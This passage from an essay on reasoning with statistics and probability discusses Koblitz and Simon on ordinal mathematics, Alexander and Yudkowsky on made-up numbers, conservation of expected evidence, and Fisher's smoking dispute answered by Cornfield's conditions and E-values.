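Koblitz, by contrast, thought the symbols were meant to inspire awe in people with little education. The blog post *Economists As Bullying Witch Doctors* (2008) quotes him as writing, "Mathematical verbiage is being used like a witch doctor's incantation." A comment under the post reproduces the abstract of a paper by Esther-Mirjam Sent about the quarrel. Two other mathematicians, Steven Weintraub and Saunders Mac Lane, took Koblitz's side and argued with Simon about continuity, domain assumptions and how to reason with ordinal quantities. They asked him, "Why not use plain English that everyone can understand?"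 Simon answered that there was little point in debating someone so insensitive to accuracy and logic. Koblitz replied to Simon's article in *Reply to unclad emperors* (1988), and the two men continued their argument in *Opinion* (1988).

The question about plain English was stronger than the answer to it. If ordinary words already contain the mathematics, readers lose nothing when a writer leaves out the equations. Equations are useful when they let someone derive a result that would be hard to follow in words, but Huntington derived nothing from his.

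Simon's defense also doesn't justify Huntington's fractions, because the result of dividing ordinal quantities depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose country A scores 4 for social mobilization and 2 for economic development, while country B scores 9 and 5. Dividing gives a frustration of 2 for A and 1.8 for B, so A is more frustrated. But if the scores only rank the countries, a researcher could just as well square the mobilization scores, which keeps them in the same order. The fractions are then 16/2 = 8 for A and 81/5 = 16.2 for B, so B is more frustrated.

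The difficulty goes beyond Huntington. *Economic Explanation, Ordinality and the Adequacy of Analytic Specification* (Katzner and Skott, 2004) holds that a model containing ordinal variables is not a viable theory unless it is linked to the unquantified things it is supposed to describe. Simon was right that people can reason mathematically about things they can't measure, but they can do much less with them than the usual notation suggests.

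### Made-up numbers

Simon defended mathematics that needs no measurements. In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), Scott Alexander went further and defended the use of made-up numbers. He describes a class on Bayes' rule in which the teacher asked students to suppose that a computer had a 5% chance of breaking down each month. One student objected that he had no idea whether his computer would break, and that any figure he gave would be invented.

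Alexander thinks the invented figure is still useful because it reflects how seldom computers break in any given month. If the true chance is 20%, a guess of 5% is off by 15 percentage points, while a number drawn at random between 0 and 100 would be off by 34 points on average.

He admits that this is too easy a victory, because nobody wants to choose numbers at random. The more serious critics of made-up numbers think that ordinary intuition works better. He answers them with an example about doctors. In a well-known problem, 1% of the women who come for screening have breast cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of the cancers, but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of the women without cancer. Most doctors say that a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of having cancer. The right answer is 7.8%, because the odds start at 1 to 99 and the positive result multiplies them by only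 80/9.6, or about 8.3.

Suppose a doctor can't remember how common breast cancer is and can't look it up. Alexander advises her to guess and do the calculation anyway. If she guesses 3%, which is three times too high, she gets 20%. Even if she guesses 10%, she gets 48%, which is a bad answer but much closer to the truth than 80%.

The example is convincing, but it is a favorable one, because the doctor made up only one of the three numbers and researchers had measured the other two. When more of the numbers are made up, their errors can multiply. Suppose she also had to guess how often the test gives false alarms, and she said 1%. With her guess of 3% for the cancer itself, she would get 71%, which is hardly any better than her intuition.

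Alexander has other evidence that intuition can be wrong by large factors. In one experiment, people were willing to spend about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. He also mentions people who approve of a war under their own party's president but are horrified by the same war under the other party's. He thinks they would find this harder if they had to put a number on the suffering war causes before they knew what the question would be. This may be the best reason for making up numbers on contested topics, because someone who has committed to a number, even a poor one, can't quietly change it after learning which side it helps.

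Alexander wants people to use the calculation as a second opinion, not to obey its result. Someone who multiplies made-up numbers can talk himself into giving everything he owns to a cult that promises a large enough reward, a mistake that intuition is good at preventing. The calculation involves no common sense, but it is unlikely to have the same biases as the person doing it.

### Yudkowsky's advice against inventing probabilities

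Eliezer Yudkowsky gives nearly the opposite advice, which is surprising because he has done a great deal to popularize Bayes' rule. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* he says the laws of probability always hold, but people often do better without trying to calculate with them. A baseball player, for example, shouldn't catch a ball by working out a probability for each place it might land. Because "Numbers should come from numbers," Yudkowsky says people usually shouldn't turn a gut feeling into a figure.

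His main example is an argument he heard at a conference on global catastrophes. Physicists had written papers showing that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the world. A speaker put the chance that the papers contained a serious error at 1 in 1,000 or more. If they did, the speaker put the chance that the collider would destroy the world at 1 in 1,000 or more as well. Multiplying the two gives a risk of at least one in a million, and the speaker thought nobody should switch the machine on.

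Yudkowsky says he would not have objected to the reasoning if the speaker had said only that the papers might be wrong and that nobody knows what would happen if they were. He objected to the numbers because they gave shaky reasoning "an undue air of authority". They also made it seem that another physics paper might lower the risk, although he was fairly sure the speaker would have given the same two figures whatever physicists had published. He would rather have debated a general rule against experiments whose safety nobody can prove with certainty. People would then have thought about past experiments and everything else such a rule would forbid.

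Yudkowsky's strongest complaint is the one about further papers. If no possible discovery would change a probability, the person stating it isn't basing it on evidence. But by giving numbers, the speaker let listeners see where they could disagree, an advantage Yudkowsky passes over. Someone could accept that one careful physics paper in a thousand contains a serious error but deny that one such error in a thousand would conceal a world-ending danger.

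Yudkowsky also admits that his attitudes are inconsistent. He would be much more alarmed by a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. Yet he doesn't believe he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He leaves the inconsistency unresolved because changing one belief at random would be like scribbling on one of two conflicting maps until they match.

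Some people think this distrust is irrational because of the Dutch book argument. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. He has spent $1.20 and will get exactly one dollar back. People can protect themselves against such certain losses only if their choices fit some consistent set of probabilities. But *The Bayesian Mindset* explains that theorems of this kind require people only to act as if they had probabilities, not to write them down. So a person who refuses to state a number hasn't yet made a mistake, though he may make one when he chooses between bets.

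Alexander and Yudkowsky disagree less than their titles suggest. Yudkowsky says that any numerical basis is probably better than a vague feeling, so he would presumably let the doctor do her calculation. Alexander recommends guessing when the guess is likely to be less wrong than intuition. The doctor has reason to think her guess is, because she has met many women and knows that few of them had breast cancer. Nobody has similar experience of colliders destroying planets, and a guess about that could be wrong by a factor of a billion without anyone noticing. They disagree about cases between these two, such as Alexander's estimate that living in North Korea is 37% as good as living in a rich country. Yudkowsky's rule would forbid that estimate. Alexander doesn't believe the figure is correct, but he values it because he is confident that the answer isn't 90%.

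### Whether refusing to give a number means counting something as zero

People who compare charities by their cost-effectiveness sometimes make a bolder claim than Alexander's, that someone who refuses to quantify a thing ends up treating it as worthless. For example, a charity might pay for equipment to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter, and each dollar might spare shrimp hundreds of hours of suffering. Most donors would say that nobody can compare the suffering of shrimp with the illness of a child, and then give all their money to a children's charity, as they would if they had decided that shrimp didn't matter at all. Since donors have to choose anyway, a rough estimate would be better than implicitly valuing the shrimp's suffering at zero.

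Critics reply that a rough estimate may be the same gut feeling expressed as a number. A donor who prefers charities tested in randomized trials may be responding to the much better evidence for them rather than ignoring the shrimp. Defenders of estimates mostly accept this and say they reject only the belief that such comparisons are impossible in principle.

Another reply is that donors have options besides estimating and trusting their gut. A donor might conclude that she has no idea which charity does more good, and choose for another reason, such as a promise she has made. The shrimp get no money, but she hasn't judged their suffering to be worth nothing, just as people who give nothing to museums don't usually think art is worthless. So the claim about the hidden zero is right about the money but wrong about what the donor must believe, though it is still a serious criticism of people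 who never notice that they have made a choice.

The dispute becomes sharper when the stakes are enormous. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability, so a very unlikely result can dominate the sum if it is valuable enough. Some philosophers use this to argue that preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else. They partly rely on the hypothesis that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for a very long time. If that is true, humanity has a vast future to gain by surviving the next century or so.

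When critics say that the evidence for this hypothesis is poor, its defenders answer that it doesn't have to be probable. Suppose that preventing extinction is worth a million units if the hypothesis is true and one unit if it is false. If the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, the expected value of preventing extinction is 10,000 plus 0.99, or about 10,001 units. So even if a critic proved that the hypothesis was 99% likely to be false, the expected value would still be about ten thousand times higher than if it were certainly false.

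Critics call this reply the nontrivial probability gambit, and they object to the 1%. Anybody can invent a story with enormous stakes, such as one in which humanity survives but a dictator then tortures everyone for a million years. If that story also gets 1%, it could cancel the benefit. At most a hundred mutually exclusive stories can each have a probability of 1%, and people can invent far more than that, so nearly all of them must have much less. The extinction hypothesis also combines several claims: the risk is high now, it will fall soon, it will fall by a factor of thousands, and it will never rise again. Its defenders need evidence that the whole combination deserves as much as 1%.

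The defenders say they meant the 1% as an illustration. They were answering critics who thought it was enough to show that the hypothesis was probably false. They are right that this isn't enough. If the stakes are a million times larger when the hypothesis is true, a critic has to show that its probability is far below one in a million before he can ignore it. But the defenders can't get a probability from the multiplication either, and without one their calculation has the same weakness as the speaker's calculation about the collider. A critic who points this out is objecting to one unsupported number, so he isn't condemning all quantitative reasoning.

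### When finding a mistake proves little

Skeptics often find an actual mistake rather than just saying that mistakes are possible. Even then, a defender can admit the mistake but deny that it matters much, because mistakes are also common in papers with true conclusions. Some writers call it the "statistician's fallacy" to assume that a statistical error is enough to refute a finding.

Finding a real and embarrassing statistical error in a paper can leave its conclusion almost as probable as before. Suppose a careful reader would find a statistical error in 60% of papers with false conclusions and 50% of papers with true ones. By Bayes' rule, finding an error multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 50/60. A reader who was 80% sure of the conclusion, at odds of 4 to 1, should then be 77% sure, at odds of 3.3 to 1.

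People with good statistical training may be especially prone to this fallacy. Someone who knows a lot of statistics and believes that cell phones cause cancer can find real faults in one study after another that reports no link. But she could have found similar faults in the studies she likes, and unless she looked for them, the ones she found are weak evidence about whether cell phones cause cancer.

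Andrew Gelman gives some support to the claim that errors are common. In *Statistics is like basketball, or knitting* (2016), he argues that applied statistics is hard, that people improve only with practice, and that we should accept incompetence "not as an aberration but as the norm" among researchers, journal referees and published papers. He says some papers still hold up because their findings are solid enough to appear despite mistakes in collecting and analyzing the data. He also admits that he can't be sure, because he was relying on the glaring errors he kept seeing, and finding out would require closely examining the statistics in a random sample of papers.

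In the paper that prompted his post, the error does matter. Researchers had asked 500 men in America and India about their facial hair and their attitudes to women. They first found no significant correlation between the thickness of facial hair and sexism. They then compared clean-shaven men with men who had each style of facial hair. Finally, they combined all the men with facial hair into one group, compared it with the clean-shaven men, and reported a significant result. Gelman gave them credit for describing these steps in the paper, but not for omitting them from the abstract.

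A researcher whose first test succeeds has little reason to try others, so this kind of error should be much more common in papers that reach false conclusions than in papers that reach true ones. If it appeared in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, a reader who was 80% sure of a paper's conclusion should be only 40% sure after finding the error. A critic who points out an error, or a defender who replies that all papers contain errors, therefore also needs to ask how often that particular error appears when the conclusion is right.

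Several of Gelman's commenters disagreed with him. One thought researchers do bad statistics because they badly want a weak study to produce something exciting, so that they can graduate or get tenure. Another complained that researchers consult one statistician after another until they get an answer they like. Gelman's comparison with knitting implies that errors come from clumsiness, in which case they will fall on true and false conclusions more or less alike, and finding one will mean little. But if errors come from ambition, they will push results toward what the researcher hoped to find, so finding one will mean more. This is a real worry on contested topics, where many researchers care about the answer.

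A different commenter defended the beard researchers, arguing that they had reported the series of analyses they did and that the paper could be read as an exploration that suggests ideas for later tests. Gelman replied that exploration is fine, but that the researchers should then have shown all the comparisons of interest instead of picking out a significant one. He added that their evidence was much weaker than they seemed to think.

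A broader objection also applies to anyone who defends a finding by saying that errors are everywhere. If researchers in a field need statistics to reach their conclusions and usually get the statistics wrong, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it seems. Defenders can answer that a field usually has many studies, but more studies help only if they don't share a flaw, such as recruiting only Western university students.

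Frequent errors therefore help defenders of statistics less than they might hope. A reader who learns that half of all sound papers contain mistakes should make less of it when a critic finds one, but should also trust the average paper less. This is why Gelman tells journalists not to assume that a published analysis is correct.

### Counting both answers against a claim

The skeptical colleague in the argument about the death penalty dismissed the chaplain's story as an anecdote and the murder rates as manipulation. Probability theory provides a way to check whether someone like him is contradicting himself. Let H be the claim that the death penalty doesn't deter murder, and let E be the event that the other colleague supports H with statistics. If not-E happens, she has argued without them. Before she speaks, the skeptic's beliefs should satisfy

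P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E),

where P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The equation is easy to derive. H can be true together with E or true without it, so P(H) is the probability of "H and E" plus the probability of "H and not-E". The probability of "H and E" is P(E) times P(H|E), and the same goes for not-E.

Yudkowsky calls this principle "conservation of expected evidence" in an essay of that name. It means that your current belief must equal the average of the beliefs you might hold after hearing the evidence, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each. An average can't be larger or smaller than all the values in it, so P(H) must lie between P(H|E) and P(H|not-E), as a post on Econlib points out.

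Suppose the skeptic gives H a probability of 0.5 and thinks there is a 0.4 chance that his colleague will use statistics. If hearing statistics would lower his belief to 0.40, then

0.5 = 0.40 × 0.4 + P(H|not-E) × 0.6,

which makes P(H|not-E) equal to 0.34/0.6, or about 0.57. If her statistics would make him trust the claim less, then the lack of them has to make him trust it more. He can't also hold their absence against her. If his belief would fall to 0.45 when she used no statistics, the average of his later beliefs would be 0.43. He would know before she opened her mouth that he was going to believe her less, and he should have started at 0.43.

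Yudkowsky's example of this mistake comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were said to try to seem virtuous. Fear in prison counted as proof, and so did calm. Anyone who attended a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, and it might have sounded reasonable. Spee noticed that opposite facts were used to prove the same thing because he had heard so many cases. A listener in an ordinary argument has the same difficulty, since he may hear a skeptic reject a statistic but not hear how the skeptic responds to an anecdote. The inconsistency is easier to catch if the skeptic has to say in advance what he would count in the claim's favor, as scientists do when they write down their predictions before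 an experiment.

An arguer can also face the catch-22 when each of her critics is being coherent. One listener may trust statistics but not anecdotes, and another the reverse, so someone will object whichever she offers.

A single skeptic may also have a good defense if he distinguishes weak statistics from strong ones. He might say that an anecdote or a carelessly chosen comparison makes him doubt the claim, because a person with a good case would have found something better. This is coherent as long as strong statistics would persuade him. Suppose he expects an anecdote with probability 0.6, weak statistics with probability 0.3 and strong statistics with probability 0.1. If an anecdote or weak statistics would each lower his belief from 0.5 to 0.45, strong statistics must raise it to 0.95. The rarer he thinks strong statistics are, the more they must raise his belief. He should therefore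 admit that they would nearly settle the matter.

The same rule applies to people who use statistics to persuade others. A campaigner who commissions a study and plans to publicize it if it supports her must accept that an unfavorable result would count against her. Yudkowsky writes that people can seek evidence only to test a theory, not to confirm it, because no honest plan for gathering evidence can be expected to raise one's confidence on average.

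Finally, a skeptic might count neither the statistics nor their absence against the claim. His belief in H would stay at 0.5 whatever his colleague said. This satisfies the equation, so his beliefs are coherent, but no evidence of that kind can change them. To justify his position, he still has to show that people would produce the same statistics equally often whether or not the death penalty deterred murder.

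## The case for letting the strength of the data decide

People can produce impressive statistics for a false claim if they want a particular result and can get it from the data. Skeptics on contested topics mostly worry about what analysts want. People who take a middle position look more at what results an analyst could get from the data. They hold that a suspicion of misuse should reduce a claim's weight in proportion to how easily a competent analyst could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. A comparison of murder rates in a few chosen states should lose most of its weight, because choosing other states might well have led to a different result. A count of deaths among many thousands of smokers and nonsmokers should lose much less.

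### How much weight a suspicion should remove

An honest study, as in the earlier example, might support a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 8. Now suppose that with probability m the analyst tuned the analysis, trying different states, years and methods until some combination supported the claim. Suppose also that the data are so weak that tuning always works. The likelihood ratio becomes

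(0.8 × (1 − m) + m) / (0.1 × (1 − m) + m).

| Chance of tuning (m) | Likelihood ratio | Belief of someone who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 52% |

Even a modest suspicion of misuse makes a supporting result much weaker evidence. When m is 0.2, the probability of such a result rises only from 0.8 to 0.84 if the claim is true, but nearly triples, from 0.1 to 0.28, if the claim is false.

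But the ratio never drops below 1, however high m is. A skeptic who believes a claim less after hearing statistics for it must also assume that tuning is more likely when the claim is false. If nobody tuned analyses of true claims and 90% of analysts tuned analyses of false ones, the ratio would be 0.8/0.91, or 0.88, and the statistics would count slightly against the claim.

The obvious argument for that premise, that people with true claims rarely need to tune, isn't enough. Suppose a proportion m of analysts would tune, but only after an honest analysis failed to support their claim. They would tune far more often for false claims, yet the ratios would be exactly those in the table, because most true claims would already have got their support honestly. The skeptic has to believe that people arguing for true claims are more scrupulous and would accept an unlucky result, and that the difference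 is large. If nobody tuned for true claims, analysts would have to tune for more than 78% of false ones before the ratio fell below 1.

Now keep the suspicion at m = 0.5 but give the researchers strong data. An honest analysis supports the claim with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false. Tuning always succeeds if the claim is true, but if it is false only 5% of attempts succeed, because few defensible choices would make the effect appear. The ratio is

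(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.975 / 0.03 = 32.5.

With weak data, the same suspicion left a ratio of 1.64. With strong data, the ratio would still be 1/0.05, or 20, even if every analyst tuned, which would take someone from even odds to 95%. A skeptic who wants to discount the result further has to argue about the data, because he has already assumed that every analyst tuned.

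### Fisher's attack on the smoking studies

The best-known test of this position is the 1950s argument over smoking, in which Ronald Fisher himself accused others of misusing statistics. He set out his objections in letters and lectures, which he collected in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959). He accepted that smokers got lung cancer more often, but he thought the campaign against cigarettes was propaganda built on a simple association, and he feared that a "catastrophic and complacent howler" would discredit statistics.

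Fisher offered two other explanations. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke. Or some people might have genes that inclined them to smoke and made them prone to cancer, in which case giving up cigarettes would not help them.

Fisher had some evidence that genes influence smoking. Among male twins in Germany, 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (about half). A critic replied that identical twins might simply copy each other. Fisher then obtained data, mostly on women, that included 27 identical pairs separated at or shortly after birth. Four of those pairs differed in their smoking, compared with five of the 26 identical pairs raised together, so copying didn't seem to explain the resemblance.

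Fisher also found an embarrassing result in the British study by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who had asked patients whether they inhaled. He calculated that if inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the men who inhaled should have been cancer patients, but only 399 were. He asked sarcastically why the researchers had not told the public that inhaling prevents cancer.

*Getting Eulered* mentions that the tobacco industry was paying Fisher as a consultant at the time. That is a reason to suspect he would have attacked the studies whatever they had found. But the twin data were real, and a reader who dismissed them because of the money would have treated Fisher the way his opponents complained he treated them. The twin data are weak because, although they show that genes affect who smokes, they provide no evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer.

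### Cornfield's answer

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied to critics of the smoking studies by working out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the results. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) quotes the central passage. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so if smoking were harmless and some other factor produced the whole difference, that factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

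Suppose that a gene causes every case of lung cancer and that carriers face the same risk whether or not they smoke. Smokers can then have nine times the cancer rate of nonsmokers only if the gene is nine times as common among them. If people without the gene sometimes get cancer too, their cases appear in both groups and pull the ratio down, so the difference in how common the gene is must be even larger. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers carry the gene, and that it multiplies the risk by ten. Counting a noncarrier's risk as 1, the average risk is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 for smokers and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for nonsmokers. The ratio is 4.8, so even a gene this powerful would explain only about half of the ninefold difference the researchers had observed.

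Cornfield's condition rules out any trait that is too common among nonsmokers. If more than one nonsmoker in nine has a trait, it can't be nine times as common among smokers, even if every smoker has it. Zwahlen (2009) reports in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of nonsmokers. To explain that, a trait would have to be present in fewer than 2% of nonsmokers. Fisher had dismissed the higher risk of heavy smokers as a restatement of the original association, but under Cornfield's condition it adds a requirement, because the gene would also have to be more common among heavy smokers than light ones.

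Cornfield and his colleagues added that "no such agent has been found or suggested." Bradford Hill later made the same point without algebra, in a passage quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. He wrote that a rival explanation would need some feature of life "so intimately linked with cigarette smoking" that it should be easy to detect.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum, whom Schield quotes, thought the advance was replacing a statement that applies to every observational study with a quantitative one about a particular study. The objection that "correlation is not causation" proves too much, because it applies to every correlation. A critic who is told that explaining this particular correlation would require a factor nine times as common among smokers can try to find one.

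Schield says that Fisher never replied, and contrasts the ninefold requirement with the twofold difference in Fisher's twin data. That comparison is too favorable to Cornfield, because the two numbers measure different things. How often twins differ in their smoking doesn't show how much more common any gene is among smokers, and Schield himself notes that Fisher's ratio was not the one Cornfield's condition requires. The fairer criticism of Fisher is that he never estimated the required ratio.

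Cornfield's calculation also didn't settle the matter by itself. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the defeat of Fisher's hypothesis in the 1950s to trends over time, because lung cancer had increased within a few decades, too fast for a change in people's genes. Fisher had anticipated this argument and said he had never meant genes to explain the increase. He added that smoking couldn't explain it either, because lung cancer had risen faster in men while smoking had increased more among women. But lung cancer takes decades to develop, so the rates of the 1950s reflected how people had smoked a generation earlier, when far more men than women smoked. The most direct test came in 1996, when a study of identical twins of whom only one smoked found more lung cancer among the smokers.

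Zwahlen reads the 1959 paper as an informal series of likelihood ratios, one for each kind of evidence. Joseph Berkson, another critic, had suggested that the studies following smokers over several years might have begun with unusually healthy nonsmokers. If that were the whole explanation, the two groups' death rates should have converged over time. Instead, the association grew stronger. That result was much more probable if smoking caused cancer than if Berkson was right.

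### The E-value

Cornfield's condition covers only how common the hidden factor is. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, also take account of how strongly it affects the disease. Suppose a factor makes the disease a times as likely and is b times as common in the exposed group. The largest risk ratio it could produce by itself is

ab / (a + b − 1).

If a is enormous, this is almost equal to b, which gives Cornfield's condition again. The E-value is the answer to a slightly different question: if a and b are equal, how large must both be to produce the observed ratio? Writing x for both and RR for the observed risk ratio, we need x² / (2x − 1) = RR. Solving for x gives

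E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For the ninefold risk of smokers, the E-value is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. To explain away that risk, a hidden factor would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 17.5 and also be 17.5 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. A factor with a weaker effect on cancer would have to be even more common among smokers. If it multiplied the risk by only ten, it would have to be 81 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

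Suppose, by contrast, that murder were 1.2 times as common in states without the death penalty. The E-value would be only 1.69. Something 1.7 times as common in those states that made murder 1.7 times as likely could explain the whole difference, and it is easy to think of candidates, such as poverty or living in a big city.

VanderWeele and Ding apply this measure to two published findings and get very different results. In one study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The researchers had not adjusted for whether the mothers smoked. Suppose smoking made such deaths four times as likely and was twice as common among mothers who didn't breastfeed. It could then account for a ratio of at most 4 × 2 / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6, which would leave 3.9 / 1.6, or about 2.4, unexplained. The E-value is 7.2. In the other study,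 breastfed children had 0.8 times the risk of leukemia that other children had. The p-value was below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an association so large. But the E-value was only 1.8, and a confounder linked to both breastfeeding and leukemia by a factor of 1.4 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. A larger sample would not have helped much with this problem, because it does much more to rule out chance than to rule out confounders.

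Many contested findings are of the weaker kind. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) estimates that mortality is 1.089 times as high when air pollution in a county is 9 micrograms per cubic meter as when it is 5, and gives an E-value of 1.40. The effect could still be real. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, whom Schield also quotes, complains that people have reversed Cornfield's argument and dismissed every risk ratio below 3. More rival explanations could account for a small ratio, but none of them need be true, and researchers can look for further evidence in repeated studies or in biology.

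The formula is also easy to get wrong. *The impossible confounder*, which applies this reasoning to the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that a and b multiplied together reach the observed ratio. A factor that triples a risk and is three times as common in one group can produce a ratio of at most 9/5, or 1.8, but under the paper's rule it could explain a ninefold difference. The mistake favors critics of the vaccines, because the rule accepts factors that are far too weak to explain the observed ratio.

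Even the correct E-value is generous to critics, because a hidden factor of the required strength might not fully explain the result, and a rare one would usually explain only part of it. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) objects that some E-value analyses assume that everyone in the exposed group has the hidden factor. For someone worried about misuse, the more serious limitation is that the E-value is calculated from the reported risk ratio, even if that ratio is misleading. If an analyst tries twenty comparisons and publishes only the largest ratio, the inflated ratio will produce an inflated E-value.

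### Which flaws matter

In *How Should We Critique Research?*, Gwern Branwen admits to having exaggerated a few criticisms of studies. To judge whether a flaw is serious, he suggests asking how likely it is that correcting it would change a decision based on the research.

One common flaw is to treat answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" as if they were ordinary numbers. This is technically wrong, but when Gwern has redone such analyses properly, the conclusions have not changed, so he thinks it would be dishonest to criticize a study for it without a special reason. Mistaking a correlation for a cause, however, can change what is worth doing. Someone who had assumed an effect was causal, and now thinks there is at most a 25% chance that it is, should expect at most a quarter of the benefit, which would make many plans no longer worth carrying out.

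The same flaw can invalidate one study and be harmless in another. If people know they are getting a treatment meant to raise their IQ, they may try harder on the test and gain the few points the researchers hoped for. Gwern sees much less danger in a cancer drug trial that counts deaths, because a patient's optimism doesn't affect the tumor and deaths are hard to fudge.

His test also applies to Fisher's point about inhaling, which was a real difficulty for the theory that smoke in the lungs causes cancer. But a smoker in 1959 was deciding whether to quit, and even a 30% chance that cigarettes multiplied the risk of lung cancer by nine was a good reason to do so. Cornfield and his colleagues reasoned in much the same way. They agreed that some areas needed more research, but said that the existing information was enough for public health measures.

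A flaw that wouldn't change a decision by itself may still matter in combination with others. If correcting each of six small flaws shrank an effect by 15%, correcting all six would shrink it by more than 60%. Gwern allows for this by asking critics to consider flaws in combination.

He also concedes that it often isn't clear which decisions depend on a piece of research. On contested topics, people also face different decisions. Someone who thinks executions are wrong whatever their effects would not change his mind about the death penalty if a study of deterrence were discredited, so by Gwern's test no flaw in that study matters to him. A legislator who would vote for executions only if they saved lives might find the same flaw decisive. Each of them can use the test to work out which flaws matter to his own decision, but they can't use it to produce a shared list of serious flaws.

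### Confidence inside and outside a model

Even a study with no known flaw may have an unknown one. Scott Alexander has described the difference between how confident you should be if a model is right and how confident you should be once you allow that it may be wrong. Suppose an election model gives the favorite a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. If one such model in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and favorites lose half the time when it does, the real chance of an upset is about 1 in 200. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the model's own figure more extreme would hardly change it.

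The possibility that data were invented limits how strongly they can support a claim. The ratio of 32.5 above holds only if the data are genuine. If there is a 2% chance that somebody invented them to support the claim, the ratio falls to about 20. Cyril Burt's correlations between twins looked like very strong data, but more pairs of twins from Burt would have added nothing.

To get past this limit, researchers need several kinds of evidence that could not all be wrong for the same reason. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer included interviews with patients, studies that followed healthy people for years, experiments on animals, and the rise in lung cancer over time. A confounder that biased the interviews would not explain why mice developed tumors in the experiments.

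Doubt about models applies to critics as well. A biologist could suspect a mistake in Fisher's mathematics without finding it, just as one could with Lord Kelvin's. But an estimate of the chance of a mistake needs a basis, and the invented figures for the Large Hadron Collider had none.

### Disputes about how strong the data are

Fisher's disagreement is a problem for the view that the strength of the data should decide. He was as competent an analyst as anyone alive and knew the main studies, yet he wrote in 1957 that the data "do not warrant the conclusions based upon them." If strong data leave a competent analyst little choice about what to conclude, his disagreement is some evidence that these data were weak.

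The worked example shows how much depends on this judgment. The ratio of 32.5 assumed that tuning would succeed only 5% of the time if the claim were false. Someone who thinks it would succeed half the time gets a ratio of 0.975/0.255, or 3.8. If both people start from even odds, the first ends up 97% confident in the claim and the second 79%, even though they agree about how many analysts cheat. On a contested topic, people who dislike a result may search harder for signs that the data are weak, and the argument about whether to trust statistics will continue as an argument about how often tuning succeeds when a claim is false.

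Researchers can try to measure the flexibility, for example by giving one dataset to many teams and comparing their answers. Using Cornfield's method, people on both sides can calculate from the published figures that a rival cause of lung cancer must be nine times as common among smokers. They can still disagree about whether such a cause exists, but that is a much narrower question than whether anyone should believe statistics about smoking.

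For small effects, the narrower question may be just as hard. Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, points out that an E-value is only a threshold for how strong a confounder must be to explain away an association, and that researchers judge informally whether it is large or small. He proposes estimating the probability that a strong enough confounder exists. The data alone can't determine that probability, because a true effect and a confounder can produce the same association, so the estimate depends on the researcher's prior assumptions about how common strong confounders are.

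### Uncertain inputs

That leads to the objection that these calculations need numbers nobody has. Suppose a listener has no idea whether tuning is rare or rampant in some field, and thinks m is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9. The right method is to average the probabilities of a supporting result first, which gives 0.89 if the claim is true and 0.505 if it is false, and then take their ratio, which is only 1.76. Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 8 and 1.08, would instead give about 4.5. That is too high because, if the claim is false, nearly all the supporting results come from the possibility that tuning is rampant, so that possibility gets more than half the weight in the combined ratio.

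Bayes' rule can therefore handle uncertainty about m, provided she can say how likely each value is. Critics object that a single number at the end conceals how little she knew at the beginning. Suppose Anna and Ben both give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads. Anna has flipped it thousands of times, while Ben has never seen it and considers every possible bias equally likely. If it now lands heads three times in a row, Anna should stay at about 50% and Ben should move to 80%. Their original 50% would have justified the same bet on the first flip, but it concealed how much more Ben had to learn.

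In extreme cases the single number can look absurd. Some critics imagine a journalist asking a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation that its makers will switch off. He says he has no idea, but when pressed for figures he spreads his belief evenly over a hundred powers of ten, with a 1% chance that the risk is between 1 in 10 and certainty, a 1% chance that it is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and so on down to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The average of these risks is about 1 in 230, although he thinks it 98% likely that the true figure is lower. If he had carried on down to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the average would have been about 1 in 2,300. He should then refuse a machine that removed the danger but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everybody, although he should accept it if the average is 1 in 230.

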